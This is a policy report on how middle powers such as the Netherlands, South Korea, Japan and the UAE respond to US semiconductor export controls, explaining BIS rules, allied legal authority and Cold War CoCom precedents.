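# How Middle Powers Position Themselves under Allied Semiconductor Export Controls

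## Which countries this concerns and what the controls cover

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful accelerators and the machines that make them, mainly to slow China's progress in AI and chipmaking. American companies design most of these chips, but they depend on a Dutch company for the machines that print the finest circuits, on a Taiwanese company for most of the manufacturing, and mostly on South Korean companies for the memory. The United States therefore needs other governments to cooperate with its restrictions, or a legal way to bind their companies without those governments' consent.

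Most of these countries have no factory for advanced chips and no company building frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Some of their companies sell tools or parts to chipmakers, others run data centres full of American chips, and many simply want to buy them.

### How an accelerator gets made

Engineers at a chip company first decide what the chip should do and lay out its transistors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists the main designers as Nvidia, which is well ahead, followed by AMD and Broadcom, all American. A chip has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so the engineers use electronic design automation, software that draws, simulates and checks the circuit before anyone pays to make the chip. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of that software, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental,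 Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Nvidia then sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch, coat, clean and inspect. Shorter wavelengths produce finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and serve the older and middle generations of chips, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and serve the newest. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024) reports that shipping one takes several Boeing 747s and that the buyer pays for ASML staff to stay with it permanently. This dependence on ASML staff matters because a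 government can restrict maintenance as well as sales.

A fast processor is little use if data reaches it too slowly. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant fixes the stacks right beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Server makers mount the packaged accelerators on boards, and data-centre operators wire thousands of them together and rent out the computing power.

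Akimitsu (2026) compiled the shares below in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few suppliers each layer of the AI industry relies on.

| Step | Where the main firms are | How few hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | United States | One firm: about 86% |
| Design software | United States, plus one German-owned firm | Three firms: 74% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, then South Korea | Taiwan: 92% |
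| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML: 100% |
| All chipmaking tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Five firms: 70% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Three firms: effectively all |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC: 90% |
| Cloud data centres | United States | Three firms: 63% |

Taiwan's 92 percent comes from 2021 research. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has since opened a plant in Arizona, so the figure is probably lower now. For tools, the United States accounted for 41 percent of value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, according to figures reproduced in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Europe's share is partly German, since the Dutch company ASML relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf.

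Data centres are the hardest step to assign to a country. American Action Forum credits US firms with 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but that figure attributes chips to the company that designed them, so Nvidia processors in an Abu Dhabi data centre count as American.

Analysts call a step a chokepoint when it has few substitutes and is hard to enter or work around. China holds none of the steps in the table, but it has a chokepoint earlier in the supply chain. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and has required licences to export it since 2023.

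### What an export control is

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for chips. A licence requirement need not amount to a ban. BIS also announces how it will review applications, and changing that policy can matter as much as changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for sales to China, subject to security conditions (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Nvidia still needed a licence for each sale, but its applications now had a better chance of approval.

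The oldest and simplest controls depend on the item and its destination. BIS lists a chip because of its performance, and an exporter needs a licence to send it to certain countries. In October 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, these came to include Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, one of which is China. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user through a permitted one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for buyers in those five countries whose parent company is American, so an American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can import chips on easier terms than a Malaysian one.

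A control can instead depend on who the buyer is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that an exporter needs a licence to supply these items to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that exporters need a licence to supply, wherever those companies are.

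End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence, anywhere in the world, when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together. The requirement also applies if the use changes later, so a data-centre owner who bought chips lawfully and then signs up a large Chinese customer may need a licence for chips already installed. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips remotely in third countries.

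Services are the remaining target, because a lithography machine slowly stops being useful without spare parts, software updates and engineers. Since 2022, American rules have limited the help that US citizens and residents may give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or have Washington impose them. It would cover servicing as well as sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. For a toolmaker's home country, restricting servicing is a bigger request than halting new sales, because it affects machines that customers bought years ago.

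In June 2026 the United States briefly extended its restrictions beyond hardware. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as DW reported. American Action Forum attributed the order to the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that global access returned about two weeks later. Because the order applied to all foreign nationals, it treated Dutch and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones.

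### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes definitions based on military capability, regional influence, conduct in international institutions and even how a state's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth test, which would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, two countries drafting some of the most demanding rules in their sample. They count a country as a middle power if no frontier developer has its headquarters there and the country still carries weight as a market, a regional influence or a regulator. France and Canada come closest to failing the first test. Mistral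 AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but outside estimates put the computing power they use below the frontier threshold, which Schwab and colleagues take from a Californian law.

This report uses a definition close to theirs, in which a middle power is a state other than the United States and China that has enough wealth, industry or regulatory weight to affect others' choices, but no developer at the AI frontier. "Non-chipmaking ally" is a narrower term for an ally or close partner of the United States that does not fabricate leading-edge chips, though it may make chipmaking tools or host data centres.

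The Netherlands meets both definitions even though it is home to ASML. The country exports lithography machines that others use to make chips, so a ban on sales to China reduces Dutch export income and leaves the Netherlands as dependent on others for accelerators as before.

South Korea is a middle power whose companies include Samsung, which makes leading-edge chips, and SK Hynix. These are two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) is an opinion piece, but the country's position in memory supports its claim, at least for accelerators. Unlike the Netherlands, South Korea has this memory to withhold, which makes it a useful comparison.

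Japan is harder to classify. Marijan and colleagues (2024) counted only TSMC and Samsung as makers of chips at 7 nanometres or below and placed Japan in a lower tier, so Japan might technically meet the definition of non-chipmaking. But it has its own chip industry to protect, one of the world's five big toolmakers (Tokyo Electron), and much of the supply of chipmaking chemicals. It fits best as a comparison case alongside South Korea, and alongside the Netherlands when the subject is tools.

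The United Arab Emirates has no defence treaty with the United States, so "partner" is a more accurate term than "ally". The UAE Embassy in Washington uses the word "partner", but an embassy would be expected to. Better evidence is that the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, in January 2026. Membership commits the UAE to little, because the founding declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) noted when Singapore signed.

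Brazil qualifies as a middle power through its regulation, as Schwab and colleagues find it legislating on AI ahead of several G7 members. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) does not include Brazil among the consortium's members, and five months later Brazil was on the new American licence list. It is doubtful that Brazil is a close partner of Washington in this field, and it is included here mainly as a test of what happens to a sizeable state outside the group.

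### What these states hold and how they respond

The controls affect countries differently depending on what they have. Toolmaking countries, mainly the Netherlands but also Germany through its suppliers, lose sales to China and service contracts. Countries that host data centres, such as the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, need a steady flow of American chips and must also monitor whom those data centres serve. The remaining countries are buyers that have neither tools others need nor much computing power, and for them the controls mean delays, paperwork or refusals. Many countries belong to more than one group, including the Netherlands, which also buys accelerators.

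Governments have four broad ways to respond. Accepting means complying with the American rule, or copying it into national law, without trying to change it. When BIS put Singapore on the licence list in November 2026, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), a first reply closer to acceptance than to protest. Shaping means trying to influence what the rules say, for instance by writing a national version. The Dutch controls on chipmaking tools name no country, but they are widely understood to be about China.

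A government resists when it disputes Washington's right to decide at all. At a meeting on 30 November 2026, trade ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in disputes among the allies, but it was relaying a POLITICO report and quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." A government bargains when it offers investment, minerals, security guarantees or political support in return for chips or an exemption.

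A state can do several of these at once. The Netherlands adopted its own controls, and in June 2026 it was listed as a Pax Silica member and lobbied against the MATCH Act. Joining in does not guarantee protection from the controls. Singapore was one of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, but eleven months later its companies needed licences that companies from the other six did not.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

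- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China, the rule that BIS (2023) later expanded.
- July to September 2023: Japan, then the Netherlands, bring their own licence rules for chipmaking tools into force.
- 5 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widens the American claim over foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.
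- 13 January 2025: BIS publishes the diffusion rule, a three-tier ranking of countries for access to accelerators, and four months later drops enforcement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
- 12 December 2025: Seven states sign the Pax Silica declaration; ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by the following August.
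- 2 April 2026: Members of the House of Representatives introduce the *MATCH Act* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: Washington suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models, which returns by 1 July.
- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access and five more licence countries takes effect and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule.
- 5 December 2026: The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, is taking his case against the MATCH Act directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

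## How American controls reach goods made in allied countries

A Japanese company can build a chipmaking machine in Japan, sell it to a customer in China and still need permission from Washington. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS maintains, an exporter first determines whether American law covers the item, making it "subject to the EAR", and then whether the particular sale needs a licence. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, many items are subject to the EAR but need no licence. Most of the dispute with allies is about whether an item is covered, because that determines whether Washington has any authority over its sale.

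### American parts

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. If an American factory makes a laser and a Dutch company stores it as a spare part, the laser is still subject to the EAR when the Dutch company ships it to Shanghai.

Once the Dutch company builds the laser into a machine of its own, the de minimis rule applies. It sets the share of controlled American content above which a foreign-made product falls under American law:

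US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product

An American part counts as "controlled" if it would itself need a licence for the same destination, so ordinary screws do not count. The manufacturer has to classify each American part to calculate the total, according to the official guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*. The threshold is 25 percent for most countries, including China, and 10 percent for a few under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and Cuba.

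A hypothetical machine that sells for 50 million euros and contains 4 million euros of controlled American parts has a US share of 8 percent. This is below both the 25 percent and 10 percent thresholds, so American law would not cover the machine under either one. It would cover the machine if the threshold were zero.

Since 2023, BIS has set the threshold at zero for certain DUV immersion lithography machines bound for factories that make advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). In December 2024 it did the same for a longer list of advanced tools going to China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries, if the tool contains an American chip on the control list. If the invented machine's only American part were one such chip, worth 40 euros, its US share would be 0.00008 percent and it would still be subject to the EAR.

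### Products of American tools

A toolmaker could respond by replacing every American part with a European or Japanese one. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) removes most of the benefit of doing so, because it depends on how a product came to exist and not on what is in it. In its simplest form, it covers a foreign product that someone made directly from certain American technology or software. It also covers the output of a foreign factory whose essential equipment derives from American technology. The version that BIS wrote for chipmaking tools in December 2024 goes one step further. Suppose that the invented machine now has no American parts at all:

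1. The machine needs a chip for its control electronics, and the toolmaker buys one from a foundry in Taiwan.
2. The foundry etched that chip with equipment based on American technology. The regulations call this equipment a "major component" of the factory, because the factory cannot produce the chip without it.
3. The chip therefore comes from a factory with American technology in an essential place.
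4. The toolmaker's machine contains the chip, is of a type that BIS lists, and is going to China, as the toolmaker knows or has reason to know. The machine is now subject to the EAR.

Only the foundry needs to have bought anything from the United States, and it may instead have bought its equipment from a non-American company that used American technology. The equipment could also be a testing machine, because BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of producing a chip. The American law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) called the word "contains" the broadest feature of the rule.

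BIS presumes that the chips in a listed machine were made with American technology. It found American-derived tools so common in chip factories that any chip inside such a machine counts as a "red flag", a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. A toolmaker could in principle show that its chips came from a factory free of American technology, but it would have to trace how other companies made, packaged and tested each chip it bought. Allen and Goldston (2025) conclude in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the rule treats "effectively all chips on earth" as American. The presumption is probably right for most chips, given the American share of the tool market.

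Each product rule combines a type of product with a destination, a buyer or a use, and by April 2026 the regulations contained more than ten such rules. A product does not fall under American law just because it contains a chip. A German dishwasher going to Beijing contains chips, for example, but BIS has not listed dishwashers. One of the rules does cover accelerators, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence to go to a data centre in a third country.

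### People and named buyers

American law also limits the help that Americans may give to Chinese chip factories, even when the machine involved is outside American controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced these limits, which apply to all "US persons", including companies. An American engineer could therefore break the law by helping to install a wholly Japanese machine.

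BIS had previously used this power mostly against weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston call it a "novel judgment" that supporting advanced chip production could amount to supporting such weapons. The rule put allied toolmakers with American staff in an awkward position, and in October 2023 BIS exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or a list of allied countries. The rule remains an obstacle for Chinese companies that want to hire Americans directly.

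In its basic form, the Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the EAR, so the maker of a European part with no American connection can sell freely to a listed company. BIS extends the restrictions by attaching numbered footnotes to some entries. Each footnote triggers its own product rule, which requires a licence for foreign goods made with American technology when the footnoted company is involved in the deal, even as an intermediary.

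The best-known case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC officially stopped making chips for Huawei, a major customer, in 2020 to comply with American rules, and Huawei temporarily left some lines of business, including consumer smartphones. But the footnote works only if the supplier knows who the buyer is. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip, and Allen and Goldston describe reports that a Chinese design company had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei.

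### The December 2024 equipment rules

BIS released these rules on 2 December 2024 because, it said, Chinese companies were still buying tools from outside the United States that depended on American technology. The package added 140 companies to the Entity List and imposed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Most of the new entries were Chinese, but Faegre Drinker notes that some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

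The package contained two new product rules for tools. One covers the most advanced equipment for any buyer in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines, but only for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS initially selected 16 companies for this group because of their part in advanced chip production or their potential to support it. By April 2026 BIS had widened the second rule to include any factory that makes advanced logic or memory chips in the countries covered by the first rule, whether or not it is listed.

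The rules also covered high-bandwidth memory. BIS exempted certain countries from the controls on chipmaking tools, but not from those on memory. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need an American licence to sell this memory to Chinese companies, even from factories in South Korea, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

### The exemption and the reason to legislate

The tool exemption covers 33 countries: 25 of the 27 EU members (all but Cyprus and Malta), plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* shows that the list was still in the regulations in March 2026.

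If a Dutch company ships the hypothetical machine to China from the Netherlands, the zero threshold and the new product rules do not require an American licence, although the company may well need a Dutch one. A South Korean company shipping the same machine from South Korea does need an American licence. The Dutch exemption from the China-wide rule depends on both the exporter's location and its nationality, so neither a Dutch company exporting from a factory in Malaysia nor a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands can rely on it. The exemption also does not cover American-made goods, so the spare laser in the Dutch warehouse is still subject to American controls.

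BIS also waives the requirement for a country that is not on the list if that country has "equivalent" controls, which BIS defines as having the item on a national control list and applying the same policy when reviewing licences. This test is demanding enough that Japan might fail it. Allen and Goldston cite a 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not presume refusal when reviewing applications under its own tool controls, whereas Washington generally does for chip sales to China. Japan is exempt because BIS put it on the list by name, but South Korea has to pass the test.

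BIS justified the 33 exemptions by noting that these governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. Having that authority is a weaker condition than having used it. Bulgaria and Portugal are exempt although neither has a significant toolmaker. The list seems to reflect diplomacy at least as much as a comparison of laws.

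The exemption gives a government with a tool industry a strong reason to write its own controls. Its companies can then apply for licenses at home instead of to a foreign agency, which would see their commercial plans and have no duty to weigh their interests. Under an older provision, the zero threshold for DUV lithography machines likewise lapses if the country of export has the machine on its own control list. According to a footnote in the American regulations, Japan listed this equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

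But an ally gains less from the exemption than it seems to. If equivalence requires the same review policy, officials in Seoul would be administering decisions largely made in Washington, and Beijing would hold them responsible. The exemption is also part of an American regulation, not a treaty, so BIS can change the list or Congress can override it. The MATCH Act would replace this incentive to legislate with an ultimatum that has a 150-day deadline.

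### What allied law can and cannot do

Whether an ally can match American controls depends partly on its own statutes. Allen and Goldston compared them for four types of control. Their findings, as of March 2025, come down to this:

| | Lists of goods beyond those agreed internationally | Named buyers | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, and can single out China | Entity List | Includes making advanced chips | Includes support for making advanced chips |
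| EU | Cannot impose them on members | None, except through sanctions | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, used for chip tools | None | As EU | As EU |
| Germany | Yes, 20 items | None | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | Yes, used for chip tools | Companies linked to mass-destruction weapons | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses | Mass-destruction weapons |
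| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, not yet used for chip tools | Based on UN sanctions | Mass-destruction weapons | Mass-destruction weapons |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chip tools for China | Own entity list | Mass-destruction weapons | None in export control law |

No ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so an allied government could control what left its own territory but usually not what its companies made elsewhere. After Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, some Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. The same could happen with chipmaking tools, although a lithography factory is harder to move than a chemical plant.

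Allied controls are also mostly neutral between countries. The Dutch government decides applications case by case, considering the destination and the buyer, and German officials told Allen and Goldston that they would need sanctions to target a single country. The agreement between the US, Dutch and Japanese governments did not restrict what Dutch or Japanese citizens could do to support advanced Chinese factories. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in 2023 that under this agreement Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to provide China with items and services that their American competitors could not.

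The EU has a common export control law but no common licensing authority. Its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulation's main list, Annex I, binds all member states and draws on agreements made in international groups. National authorities process licence applications and investigate and prosecute violations. A member state must require a licence for a listed item, but it can approve every application it receives.

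Article 9 lets an EU member control unlisted goods on its own for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands relied on it for its chip tool controls. Spain, France, Germany and Italy have also adopted national controls. The EU publishes these national lists so that other members can take them into account, but Allen and Goldston found that governments consult one another too little and that their legal frameworks differ. The EU can sanction named foreign companies only if every member government agrees.

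Several of these gaps have narrowed since the comparison:

- **Netherlands:** in April 2025 new licence requirements took effect for some measuring and testing equipment.
- **Taiwan:** in June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to its entity list. Allen and Goldston had found no ally publicly restricting Chinese AI and chip companies in this way.
- **Japan:** in October 2025 it tightened its controls on unlisted goods that could end up in conventional weapons.
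- **EU:** in November 2025 it added advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment to Annex I, including items that Russia had blocked in international negotiations. All 27 members now have to require licences for them.

The EU change matters most for the law because it shows that the EU can extend its common list without Russia's consent, at least where its member states already agree. It does not create a European Entity List or a European product rule.

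Gaps in legal authority explain only part of the difference between American and allied controls. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under a law from 1949, and the Dutch used a regulation that was already in force. South Korea changed its trade law in August 2024 so that it could adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but seven months later it had not used the new power on advanced chip technology. American officials reportedly asked Germany in 2024 to restrict the optical components that Zeiss makes for lithography machines. Germany had the authority to do so but was reluctant. These cases support Allen and Goldston's conclusion that willingness to act and capacity to enforce matter in addition to legal authority.

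### The legal objection and the American answer

International law generally allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Neither basis gives the United States jurisdiction over a Dutch company that sells a Dutch machine from a Dutch port. The European Community objected on these grounds in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a company does not come under American jurisdiction by using American goods or technology.

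American industry has been uneasy too, for commercial reasons. SIA (2024), the trade association of American chip companies, described the October 2022 controls as unilateral and "novel and complex," including the restrictions on foreign-made items shipped from outside the United States.

BIS defends the rules by saying that Chinese buyers were getting tools that foreign companies could not have made, or that would not work, without American technology or chips that depend on it. The United States already restricted the same tools when they were made in American factories, so BIS argues that leaving the foreign versions unrestricted would let American technology reach the factories it was targeting. BIS adds that Congress authorized it to protect national security in this way, and that it limited the rules to particular tools and buyers and exempted most allies.

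The national security concern is serious, and before 2022 there was a loophole that let Chinese companies get restricted American equipment and spare parts through foreign partners. But an act of Congress determines only what BIS may do under American law, not whether the Netherlands has to accept the result. The argument for American control is also much stronger for some links to the United States than for others. A company that buys an American laser can be expected to accept conditions on its resale, but a toolmaker that buys a Taiwanese chip tested on equipment derived from American software never agreed to anything with an American supplier.

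On BIS's reasoning, the Dutch government could require a licence whenever Nvidia sold a chip printed on an ASML machine, in California or anywhere else. Washington would probably not accept that. China has also given itself the power to apply some of its export controls abroad, so allied companies may face conflicting American and Chinese rules. Under BIS's regulations, complying with American controls does not excuse a company from obeying foreign law.

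The penalty may matter more to a company than the legal merits. BIS can issue a denial order against a foreign company, cutting it off from goods subject to the EAR. A European toolmaker could have the better argument in international law but be unable to risk losing its American parts and software.

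## How allies shared decisions under CoCom and Wassenaar

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies decided together which goods to keep from the Soviet Union and China. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in November 1949 and closed in March 1994. A single member could veto a new control or block another member's sale. No ally has that power over American chip controls, so CoCom is the obvious precedent for giving allies a say. In practice, the veto helped smaller members less than the rule suggests.

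### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Seven countries began work in January 1950: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists 17 participants by the end of the Cold War: all the NATO members except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

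CoCom members kept three common lists, for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it covered goods such as computers and jet engines that have both civilian and military uses. The industrial list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the strictest grade to communist countries without permission. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a set quantity. For goods in the lowest grade, they had to report sales and monitor how buyers used the goods. The strictest grade grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 149 by 1976.

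Adding or removing an item took unanimous agreement, and so did any exception for a particular sale. If a French company in the 1970s wanted to sell Moscow a computer on the embargo list, the request went through these steps:

1. The company applied to the French government, which could refuse at once.
2. If the government supported the sale, it took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris.
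3. Each delegation consulted its capital. In Washington, five departments reviewed the request, with advice from the CIA.
4. Members had 18 days to decide, then an automatic two-week extension, then further weeks if the French agreed to wait.
5. If any member objected, the others expected France to refuse the licence.

France could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception", which members did about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom and settled them privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. CoCom could not punish anyone. Each member ran its own licensing, customs checks and prosecutions, and CoCom had about 14 staff in the 1980s.

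Every member had the same veto, but the United States used it far more than the others. OTA's figures cover 5,322 exception requests from 1974 to 1977, 42 percent of them American. Members refused 101 requests, none of them American, which was only about 3 percent of the requests from other countries. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals. But governments also withdrew requests, probably in some cases because they expected a refusal. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved, and only $1 million of the withdrawn total was American.

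Delay could have the same effect as a veto, and the United States missed the deadlines more than any other member. Congress's auditors checked 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. Foreign companies suspected the United States of stalling their sales to help American competitors, but a panel that looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia in the 1980s found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

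Allies accepted all this at first because they needed American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, although it never did. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid, and by 1979 OTA thought Washington had lost its economic leverage.

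Members stayed because CoCom was useful to them in other ways. The list gave Japan an excuse to refuse when Moscow or Beijing asked for something sensitive, and some West German officials believed that the Japanese would be less careful without it. CoCom's informality also helped, since governments did not have to defend the arrangement in public. The United States tried to turn CoCom into a treaty organisation in the early 1980s but gave up after Western European delegates warned that their parliaments would refuse, according to Tech Insider's *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*. Secrecy made consent easier to obtain, but only a few ministries gave it, and most voters did not know what their governments had agreed to.

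### Britain breaks with the China list, 1957

China came under CoCom's controls in 1950, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. During the Korean War, members created a separate China Committee with a stricter list than the Soviet one, and officials called the gap the "China differential". The stricter list remained after the fighting stopped in 1953. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) names Britain, Japan, France and West Germany as the main sources of pressure to relax it, largely for commercial reasons. Norway, Denmark and Portugal also objected on principle to treating China differently.

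Britain worked within the rules for years. In January 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that any relaxation needed consultation with allies but that the exceptions procedure gave Britain "some latitude", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. Member governments made exceptions to the China controls worth $79 million in 1956, and in the second half of that year they relied mainly on a procedure that let them ship first and notify the others afterwards.

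The U.S. secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned Harold Macmillan that unilateral action would bring a "collapse of the entire cooperative structure" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). But Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, was under pressure at home. By April more than 100 members of Parliament had backed a motion against the embargo, as the British ambassador reminded the Americans (Caccia, *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*).

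On 7 May, France proposed ending the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items if members tightened control over the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support, so a small group of delegates drafted a compromise, which Washington and most of the others accepted on 23 May. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc.

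Dulles's prediction was wrong. Lloyd told the Commons that he expected most members to follow Britain (Hansard). The China Committee stopped operating separately that year, and CoCom lasted another 37 years. President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in the differential. Macmillan wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that he was pleased the split had caused little trouble in Congress or the press. The United States kept its own total embargo on China.

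Britain avoided serious consequences partly because little was at stake. The CIA estimated that relaxing the China controls to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million a year in prices and transport. Britain was also not alone, and it still followed the Soviet list. But an opposition member complained that the talks had taken more than three years. The delay was largely due to the unanimity rule, which lets any member block new controls but also lets one member keep an old control in place when most of the others want to drop it.

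### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration wanted to punish the Soviet Union. One target was a 3,000-mile pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. American officials proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list, but the allies resisted. They saw CoCom as a way to limit Soviet military strength, and a gas pipeline had little to do with that.

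Washington then acted alone on 22 June 1982, when the Commerce Department extended its ban to foreign companies that used American goods or technology, a precursor of today's foreign direct product rule. In an oral history for ADST, an association that interviews diplomats, an American energy policy official of the time recalled a "huge and bloody" argument within the administration before the president approved the extension. Its defenders worried that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas, and the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the administration for its toughness.

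European governments responded with their own orders. France told the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to make and ship its compressors for the pipeline. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid seven British companies from complying with the embargo, according to Hansard (1986). The European Community formally protested in August and called on Washington to withdraw the rules. Hardt and Gold (1982) recorded in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, that French, British, Italian and West German companies all defied the ban.

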